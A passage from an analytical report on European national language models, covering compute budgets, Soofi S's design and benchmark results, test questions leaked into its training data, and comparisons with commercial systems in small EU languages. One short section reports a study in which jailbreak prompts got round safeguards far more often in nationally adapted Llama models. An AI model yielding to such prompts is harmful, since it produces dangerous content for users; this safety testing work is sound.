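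### EUROPA

In February, before the order, the European Commission had already opened a competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, to build a much larger model. On 19 June, a week after the order, it chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, as the winner. According to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the consortium will build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters for all 24 official EU languages. The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year.

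Virkkunen said EUROPA would show that Europe "can match the best". Parameter count is a poor guide to whether it can. Meta's largest Llama 3 had 405 billion parameters, and training it on A100 chips would take nearly six times the GPU-hours that OpenEuroLLM has received, though newer chips would take fewer.

A developer can reach 400 billion parameters far more cheaply by building a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose EUROPA used a tenth of them and trained on as many tokens as Llama 3:

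6 × 40 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a tenth of the computing used for Llama and less than was used for Apertus 70B. Such a model could be very useful, and would probably be better than one with 40 billion parameters in total. But the effort behind it would be much smaller than the headline figure suggests, and the leading laboratories have made a lot of progress since 2024.

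Covering 24 languages adds to the cost of training, as the formula of Longpre and colleagues shows. EUROPA's builders can avoid most of this added cost by training on far less Maltese text than French, as other European projects have done.

### Soofi S: a German model with an American design

Soofi S, a smaller mixture-of-experts model released in July 2026, is the most useful evidence so far on how giving one national language more weight in training affects a model's English. The German consortium trained it from scratch on German and English, and hopes companies and public authorities will adapt it for tasks such as analysing technical documents and writing code. Nicolas Flores-Herr, the project's technical lead, says in Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe* that the model is not meant as "yet another general-purpose chatbot".

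*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 52 layers. In each of 23 layers, most of the parameters are in 128 blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router picks the six experts that seem most suitable, and two more are always used. As a result, the model uses only 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for any one token.

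Another 23 layers, of a type called Mamba-2, save memory by keeping a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens. In an ordinary language model, every layer keeps a full record of those tokens and rereads it for each new one, which becomes slow when the text is long. Only the remaining six layers of Soofi S work this way. With 32 users at once and texts of 40,000 tokens, Soofi S generated about 4,800 tokens a second on one processor, roughly nine times as many as Mistral's Ministral 3 14B. For an authority with a few processors and many long files, this speed could matter more than a point or two on a test.

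Training ran from 24 March to 13 May 2026 in Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich. It took about 253,000 GPU-hours on up to 512 Nvidia B200 processors, not the 1,024 in earlier reports about the project. The model trained on 26.7 trillion tokens, and only the active parameters count towards the computing:

6 × 3.2 × 10⁹ × 26.7 × 10¹² ≈ 5.1 × 10²³ operations

This is practically the same as for Prelude 9B and EuroLLM 22B, and about a twelfth of the figure for Apertus 70B.

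Critics objected that 26.7 trillion tokens were too many for a model of this size. A rule from Google DeepMind puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, and Soofi S had over 800, or more than 8,000 per active parameter. Michael Fromm, one of the technical leads, replied that the rule doesn't carry over to mixture-of-experts models, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). A simpler answer is that the rule gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users has good reason to train a small model for longer.

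### Where the German came from

German made up 7.2% of the first 20 trillion tokens. The team raised the share to 15.3% for the next 6.6 trillion, when it used its best text and mostly a falling learning rate. Over the whole run, German made up about 9%, or 2.4 trillion tokens, which is more than Prelude had for all its non-English languages combined.

Even German, one of the best-supplied languages in Europe, did not have that much good text. In the first phase the team repeated the best tenth of the German pages in HPLT 3.0 more than eight times, though repeated text is thought to lose value quickly after four passes. It also bought a licence for 193 million articles from 916 newspapers and trade journals, and added a lot of text machine-translated from English, including the German part of MultiSynt/MT. Droste and colleagues call the supply of high-quality German the main bottleneck for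 further progress.

The newspaper licence prevents the team from publishing all of its data. The articles make up 1.3% of the first phase, and Droste and colleagues say that others could rebuild about 99% of the mixture.

### The scores, and what they say about the trade-off

The table gives average scores for base models on the consortium's English and German tests, and on one test of German proficiency. The two averages cover different tests, so scores should be compared only within a column.

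| Model | Active parameters | English | German | German proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 3 billion | 77.3 | 85.3 | 88.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3 billion | 76.7 | 80.7 | 73.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 75.8 | 74.7 | 73.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 71.1 | 79.4 | 81.2 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 23 billion | 68.9 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| ALIA 40B | 40 billion | 66.7 | 74.9 | 65.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 14 billion | 77.8 | 84.3 | 89.5 |
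| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 79.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 3 billion | 81.3 | 87.6 | 94.0 |

Soofi S beat every other European public model in both German and English. It also beat Olmo 3, a fully open American model, by 10.6 points in German and 1.5 in English. Google's Gemma 3 scored about the same as Soofi S in German and slightly higher in English.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano is the best comparison for judging the trade-off, because the Soofi team copied its design without changes and the two models differ mainly in their training text. Soofi S scored 4.6 points higher in German and 0.6 points higher in English. On German proficiency, it scored 15 points higher.

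One reason English didn't suffer is that the German data displaced hardly any of the English data. Fromm says that Nvidia trained its own models on up to 25 trillion tokens, and languages other than English made up 5% of the Nemotron mixture. If Nemotron 3 Nano was trained on the full 25 trillion, about 23.8 trillion were English, code and mathematics. Soofi S was trained on about 24.2 trillion tokens of the same kinds. The German was added on top of these, like the other languages in the experiments where Foroutan and colleagues let the token budget grow, and the result was similar.

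The comparison isolates the effect of the training data, as Droste and colleagues write, but the data differ in more than German. The Soofi team also used more academic text, more good web pages and less artificial web text than Nvidia. These choices affected the English scores. Soofi S did better than Nemotron on 12 of the 17 English tests with published results, but by far the biggest gains, 15 and 17 points, were on two tests of competition mathematics and can't have come from German web pages. Without those two tests, the average gain in English is about 0.4 points, which is negligible. A team can apparently give a tenth of a very long training run to German without any measurable loss in English, but there is no sign that the German improved the English.

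Soofi S improved most on German proficiency and on everyday common sense in German. It did slightly worse than Nemotron on competition mathematics in German (56.0 against 58.1) and on one of two German programming tests. More German text improved the model's German much more than its ability to solve problems posed in German, which fits the results from the Finnish model Poro.

Qwen3.5 scored higher than Soofi S in both languages, and 5 points higher on German proficiency, although Alibaba did not design it for German and it uses as few parameters per token. It beat Soofi S by 20 points on competition mathematics in German. The two tied at 61.2% on questions about Germany itself, such as those from driving-licence exams. Giving German more weight in training clearly helped the Soofi team improve on Nvidia's recipe, but a general-purpose model with a better recipe matched or beat Soofi S without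 it.

### Test questions in the training data

The scores should be read with some caution. Soon after the release, outside users searched the published training data and found reworded questions from GPQA, a hard science test on which the consortium had reported results. The team had deliberately included reworded practice questions from 25 standard tests to teach the model their format. But GPQA has no separate practice questions, and its actual test questions are labelled "train", so a program that selected files by label included them.

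The team removed GPQA from all the models' results and recalculated the averages; the table gives the new ones. It found the same mistake with three other tests that it had not used. Nobody had noticed the problem during training because the model's GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 without any suspicious jump. Outsiders could find the error only because the team had published its data. Users of Gemma or Qwen cannot check those models' data in the same way.

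The practice questions deliberately included in training remain a reason to doubt the scores, although other developers, including Nvidia, also train on material derived from tests. The programming results add to that doubt. Soofi S beat all the other models in the table on two old and widely copied English programming tests, but it scored 31.0 against Nemotron's 38.1 on LBPP, a newer test designed to avoid leaked questions. According to The Decoder, Ellamind, a member of the consortium, repeated the evaluation with questions it had kept secret and confirmed the overall results, though a test by someone outside the consortium would be more convincing.

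### How sovereign Soofi S is

Soofi S is a sovereign model by the standard that ministers set in June, but building the next one without American help would be much harder. Nvidia supplied the chips, the design and the main training software, and the consortium took most of its English, code and mathematics data from collections that Nvidia had filtered or generated.

Instead of training from scratch, the team could have continued pretraining Nemotron 3 Nano, which Nvidia had already published, on the same 2.4 trillion tokens of German. This would have taken about a tenth of the computing, or somewhat more with replay. But the team would have learned less about pretraining and would not have known every source in the model's training data. Only a second run could show whether the German would also have been worse.

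In late July the instruction-following and reasoning versions were still in beta tests, and a larger model, Soofi L, was in training. When the base model had to pick out the most frequent words from texts longer than 32,000 tokens, it was right about 3% of the time, against 60 to 64% for Nemotron. This weakness matters for its intended use. The two models did about equally well on the other 12 long-text tasks, so the team can probably fix it with suitable training examples, but a company that wants to analyse long technical documents should test for it first.

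## How the models compare with commercial systems in Europe's languages

Droste and colleagues compared Soofi S only with 15 other open models, which anyone can download, and *EuroLLM-22B* also compares its model only with open ones. An Estonian or Polish official can't use these results to judge whether ChatGPT or Gemini would do the job better. Much of the case for national models rests on the belief that foreign companies serve small languages badly, and other researchers have now tested that belief.

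### Fourteen games in 30 languages

Hakimov and colleagues had nine models play 14 dialogue games in the 24 official EU languages and six others, including Ukrainian and Chinese. Each model plays with copies of itself. In Taboo, one copy describes a word without using forbidden words, and the other guesses it. In Deal or No Deal, two copies negotiate how to divide a set of items. A program gives the instructions in the language being tested, checks every reply against the rules and stops the game if the model breaks the required format.

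Each model played 400 games per language, except in Chinese, where it played 380 because a game about five-letter words doesn't work in that language. That comes to about 108,000 games in total. The score is the share of games the model finished, multiplied by its average result in them, so a model that finishes 80% of its games with an average result of 75 out of 100 scores 60. The last column covers all 30 languages.

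| Model | English | German | Polish | Greek | Estonian | Irish | Maltese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (commercial) | 91.8 | 90.7 | 89.5 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 84.9 | 92.0 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (commercial) | 84.4 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 75.5 | 81.8 | 76.3 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 64.3 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.8 | 70.1 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 58.1 | 37.8 | 64.3 | 58.5 |
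| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 68.2 | 63.0 | 57.1 | 51.3 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 50.6 | 57.9 | 59.7 | 47.6 | 41.4 | 16.9 | 34.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 55.6 | 42.5 | 45.9 | 54.9 | 46.8 | 32.4 | 40.1 | 46.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.6 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 19.3 | 12.3 | 40.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 21.4 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 19.1 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 16.0 |

GPT-5.4 played as well in Estonian and Maltese as in English. Both commercial systems beat every open-weight model in all 24 official EU languages. The weaker of the two led the best open-weight model by 5.6 points in Greek and 35.8 in Irish. The open-weight models generally did worse in languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between performance and the amount of text. For the commercial systems, the correlation was practically zero.

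The claim that foreign models serve small languages badly is therefore out of date for the best commercial systems, at least in these games. It still holds for most of the models a ministry could download and run itself, which weakens the case for hosting a foreign model more in Ireland than in Germany. One exception is DeepSeek, which scored almost the same in Maltese as in English, though it did badly in Irish.

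Hakimov and colleagues infer that serving languages equally well requires text from beyond the open web, such as broadcasters' archives. That may be right, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data. Their models' ability in Maltese might come from such sources, from translated text, or from cross-lingual transfer in very large models.

Neither size nor origin explains well how the open-weight models rank. France's Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters but averaged 10 points less than Google's Gemma 4, which has 26 billion. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6, both from China, did best in Chinese, but GPT-5.4 beat them there by 20 and 30 points respectively.

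### How far to trust the games

Apertus was the only publicly funded European model in the study and, at 8 billion parameters, the smallest of the nine. It scored only 21.4 in English, so most of its difficulty was with the games rather than with any particular language. Hakimov and colleagues left out EuroLLM, Teuken and Salamandra because each model needs two to four days to play the games in every language. The study therefore shows how good the commercial systems are in small languages, but it provides very little evidence of how close the European public models come.

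GPT-5.2 translated the game instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected them. Native speakers checked the translations in only six languages, including three official EU languages (German, Greek and Hungarian). Some of the translations were probably harder to play with than others. Both commercial systems scored much lower in Spanish than in Estonian (85.2 against 92.3 for GPT-5.4, and 70.0 against 81.8 for Claude), though it is hard to believe that either knows Estonian better. Each model played only once in each language, so small differences in score mean little.

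Comparing models within one language is safer than comparing them across languages, because every model received the same instructions. The models that translated the instructions came from the same two companies as the top-scoring systems, and may have used phrasing that suited those systems. But the commercial systems also led by at least 16 points in English, which needed no translation.

The games also reward strict rule-following, which is only part of what an official needs. Nemotron 3 Ultra came third in English but ranks 91st on LMArena, a public site where users vote for the better of two answers. Each model also ran on its default settings, so some may have reasoned longer than others before each move.

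The two commercial systems in the study were older than their makers' latest, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both from June 2026. The best commercial systems may therefore lead by more than the table shows.

### Paying more for less

Across all the models, the median language other than English cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower. In Irish, the median model cost 2.2 times as much as in English and achieved 58% of its English score, so its score per euro was roughly a quarter of that in English.

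The commercial systems also cost more outside English, GPT-5.4 in all 29 other languages and Claude Opus 4.8 in all but Chinese. Claude's tokeniser produces about 50% more tokens per word than the median model's. Gemma 4, by contrast, gave better value in twelve languages than in English, and nearly twice the value in Portuguese. Apertus's Irish games cost 15 times as much as its English ones. Its tokeniser can't account for a gap that large, so the Irish games must have involved far more text.

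### Translated tests and native ones

Most comparisons between languages use tests rather than games, and it matters a great deal who wrote the questions. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) sorts European tests into three kinds: those people wrote in the language itself or translated by hand, machine translations that people at least partly checked, and machine translations with little or no checking. The last kind is cheap and gives every language the same questions. For the EU20 collection, for example, researchers used DeepL to translate five English tests into 20 European languages.

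Machine-translated tests can be very poor. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked samples of the tests used for Icelandic. They found errors in all 250 questions sampled from a machine-translated test of everyday common sense, and almost all were severely flawed. In a translated general-knowledge test, fewer than 10% of the questions were sound, though they checked only 28 and often disagreed about how bad a question was. The sample from a pronoun test that people had translated and adapted to Iceland contained no severely flawed questions.

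Human translations can also contain errors. Belebele, the reading test used for Greek and many other languages, was translated by fluent experts without machine translation, according to its makers. In one Icelandic question, the correct answer is the country Turkey, but the option reads *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird.

A badly translated question doesn't always spoil a test, because a model can often infer the original English. When translation errors make a question unanswerable, every model loses the point, which narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad models. Questions about American life instead favour models with more knowledge of America.

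Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, cite research in which scores on tests adapted to a country correlated at 0.68 with people's judgments of the models, compared with only 0.47 to 0.49 for translated tests. This is a reason for caution about EuroLLM's published scores, because its tests of knowledge and reasoning in languages other than English are all versions of English tests.

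### Questions about Poland

Polish has a good native test with 600 questions about the country's history, geography, traditions and arts, and about Polish grammar and vocabulary. People compiled the questions by hand, and some require the model to supply a name or a date itself. Ociepa and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Model | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 95.83 |
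| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.83 |
| Bielik 11B v3 | 71.83 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.00 |
| PLLuM 12B | 69.67 |
| Bielik 11B v2.6 | 65.50 |

Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter model adapted from a French one, did well for its size. It tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with Kimi K2, a Chinese model about 90 times larger. The test had 600 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, so Bielik's deficit against GPT-5.1 is probably real but modest.

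Gemini got about 25 of the 600 questions wrong, while Bielik got 169 wrong. If the purpose of a Polish model is to know Poland better than foreign models do, Bielik was already far behind an American one on the best available test.

Bielik also falls further behind on professional knowledge. On questions from the Polish examinations for medical specialists, it scored 50.2%, against 69.2% for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. PLLuM 12B and EuroLLM 9B scored lower, at 38.5% and 36.0%. A small model can apparently learn a lot about Polish culture from Polish text, but it has less capacity for other knowledge.

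### Exams and declensions in Estonian

Lillepalu and Alumäe built their test entirely from Estonian sources. It includes 1,614 questions from national school exams and 800 from a board game, most of them about Estonia. In another part, the model has to put an adjective and a noun into one of Estonian's 14 cases, for example by turning *kollane päevalill* ("yellow sunflower") into *kollase päevalille* ("of a yellow sunflower"). The final column averages six tests, including two not shown here.

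| Model | School exams, % | Board game, % | Declension, % | Finding a word from its definition, % | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 88.9 | 95.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 90.5 | 81.6 | 93.7 | 57.0 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 75.5 | 93.4 | 52.9 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 88.0 | 59.8 | 87.6 | 43.5 | 53.3 |
| EstLLM 8B, early version | 57.5 | 58.6 | 81.1 | 32.7 | 45.4 |
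| GPT-4o mini | 78.4 | 52.5 | 55.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 61.0 | 50.8 | 64.4 | 33.8 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.6 | 45.9 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 13.2 | 24.4 |

The best commercial systems won easily here too, including on questions about Estonia itself. But the two European models beat Gemma 3, which is three times their size, and EstLLM slightly outscored GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's cheap model at the time. Adapting Llama to Estonian raised its declension score from 10% to 81%, above the 68% of the largest Llama 3.1, but raised its exam score by only three points. As with the Finnish model Poro and the German Soofi S, training on native text improved command of the language much more than general knowledge.

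Estonian users liked the finished EstLLM better than its exam results would suggest. Dorkin and colleagues ran a public website where people asked any question and chose between two anonymous answers. Among open-weight models, the best version of EstLLM shared first place with four much larger ones, including DeepSeek V3 with 685 billion parameters. The tie partly reflects a shortage of votes. DeepSeek scored 73 points higher, which on the usual scale means it would win about six comparisons out of ten. The published ranking doesn't include the commercial systems that were also on the site.

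A supplier's newer model can be worse in a given language than its older one, as both native tests show. Claude's average in Estonian fell from 62.6 to 52.6 between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and its Polish culture score fell from 81.5 to 71.0 between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5. The settings may explain some of this, since Lillepalu and Alumäe kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. Even so, a company that improves its model at programming may not notice, or mind, that it has become worse at Estonian. National models can also get worse from one version to the next, but an authority that has downloaded the old version can keep using it.

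### Home-grown models on their own countries

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do best on questions about their home countries in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. They gave ten models multiple-choice questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams in six countries. On average, the models got 77.33% right in their home language and 64.95% in the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). If the home language made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in nine.

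The gap of 12 points also overstates the advantage of sovereign models, because the ten models include two American baselines, GPT-4o and Llama 3. These scored 100% and 97% on the American questions, which were easy for all the models. Without them, the averages are 72.0% at home and 63.4% elsewhere.

Comparing models on the same questions avoids the problem of some countries' tests being easier. A Thai company and AI Sweden each adapted the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to their region's languages, but neither adapted model beat Meta's own chat version. The Thai model scored 45.8% on the Thai questions, against 47.1% for Meta's. The Swedish model, tested in Norwegian, scored lower than Meta's by the equivalent of one question in 101. GPT-4o got 95% of the Norwegian questions right.

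The Korean company Naver had more success with HyperClovaX, which scored 71.7% on Korean questions. That was at least 14 points more than any foreign model except GPT-4o, which scored 87.6%. A serious effort in the national language can therefore bring an advantage over most foreign models, but lightly adapting a small model may bring none. All of these models date from 2024, and the two adapted ones are weaker evidence about Europe's newer projects than the Polish and Estonian results.

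### Adapted models and safety

Chae and colleagues also tried to make the models produce harmful answers. They took ten requests, on subjects such as crime and self-harm, and inserted each into 75 different prompts designed to get round safeguards. These attempts succeeded 15.6% of the time with Meta's Llama 3 and two to three times as often with the Thai and Swedish versions. The rates for the models from smaller national companies ranged from 32.2% to 73.6%.

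Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests mainly in post-training, and further training for another purpose can weaken those refusals. A team that adapts a foreign model therefore has to test the model's safeguards again, and in the national language. The study used only one kind of attack, so the percentages could be quite different with another. The comparison with Llama is still informative because the adapted models started from Llama's parameters.

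### What a weaker model is good for

Defenders of national models can accept most of these results and still argue, partly on grounds of cost, that an authority doesn't need the best model for every job. Bielik's developers chose its size so that it would run on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 22 gigabytes, and compressed versions need less. A clinic or a town hall could run it on a single computer with such a card.

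Soofi S needs a larger machine, but it runs at 4,800 tokens a second, or about 17 million an hour. If the processor costs 10 dollars an hour to rent and is always busy, a million tokens cost about 60 cents, against the 15 dollars that OpenAI charges for a million output tokens from GPT-5.4. An authority that uses less than about 4% of the processor's capacity would pay less with OpenAI, even before it hires anyone to look after the machine.

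A large tax office might reach that level of use, while a small municipality would probably have to share. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has the same design and runs just as fast, so the saving is an argument for small, efficient models in general. Soofi S's particular advantage is its better German.

For some narrow tasks, a small national model may be good enough, or better than the foreign models an authority could host. Judging by how well the two models decline Estonian words, EstLLM is a better candidate than Gemma 3 for an Estonian office that wants to correct the grammar of confidential letters on its own server. It probably isn't the better candidate for an office that needs answers to medical or legal questions, because small models are weakest in general knowledge.

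Defenders also point out that outsiders can inspect published training data. The Decoder reported that users found the leaked test questions in Soofi S's training data this way. Nobody outside Google can check whether Gemini's training text contained any of the 600 Polish questions. Publishing the data helps an authority judge how far to believe a model's score, though it doesn't make the model's answers more accurate.

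### Evidence of use

There is much less evidence on whether officials use national models. Fraunhofer IIS presents Soofi S as an alternative to non-European models for public administration, among other users. But the Soofi Project's *Soofi S Base*, which describes the model, limits it to research and development, and the chat and reasoning versions are also only previews. GPT-NL's first trials all involved its makers or bodies close to them. In Poland, HIVE AI's grant covered preparations for trials in public offices.

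Such trials can show that a model works in an office, but they don't measure demand. Measuring demand would require counting the officials who keep using the national model when they also have a commercial one, and comparing the work they produce with each.
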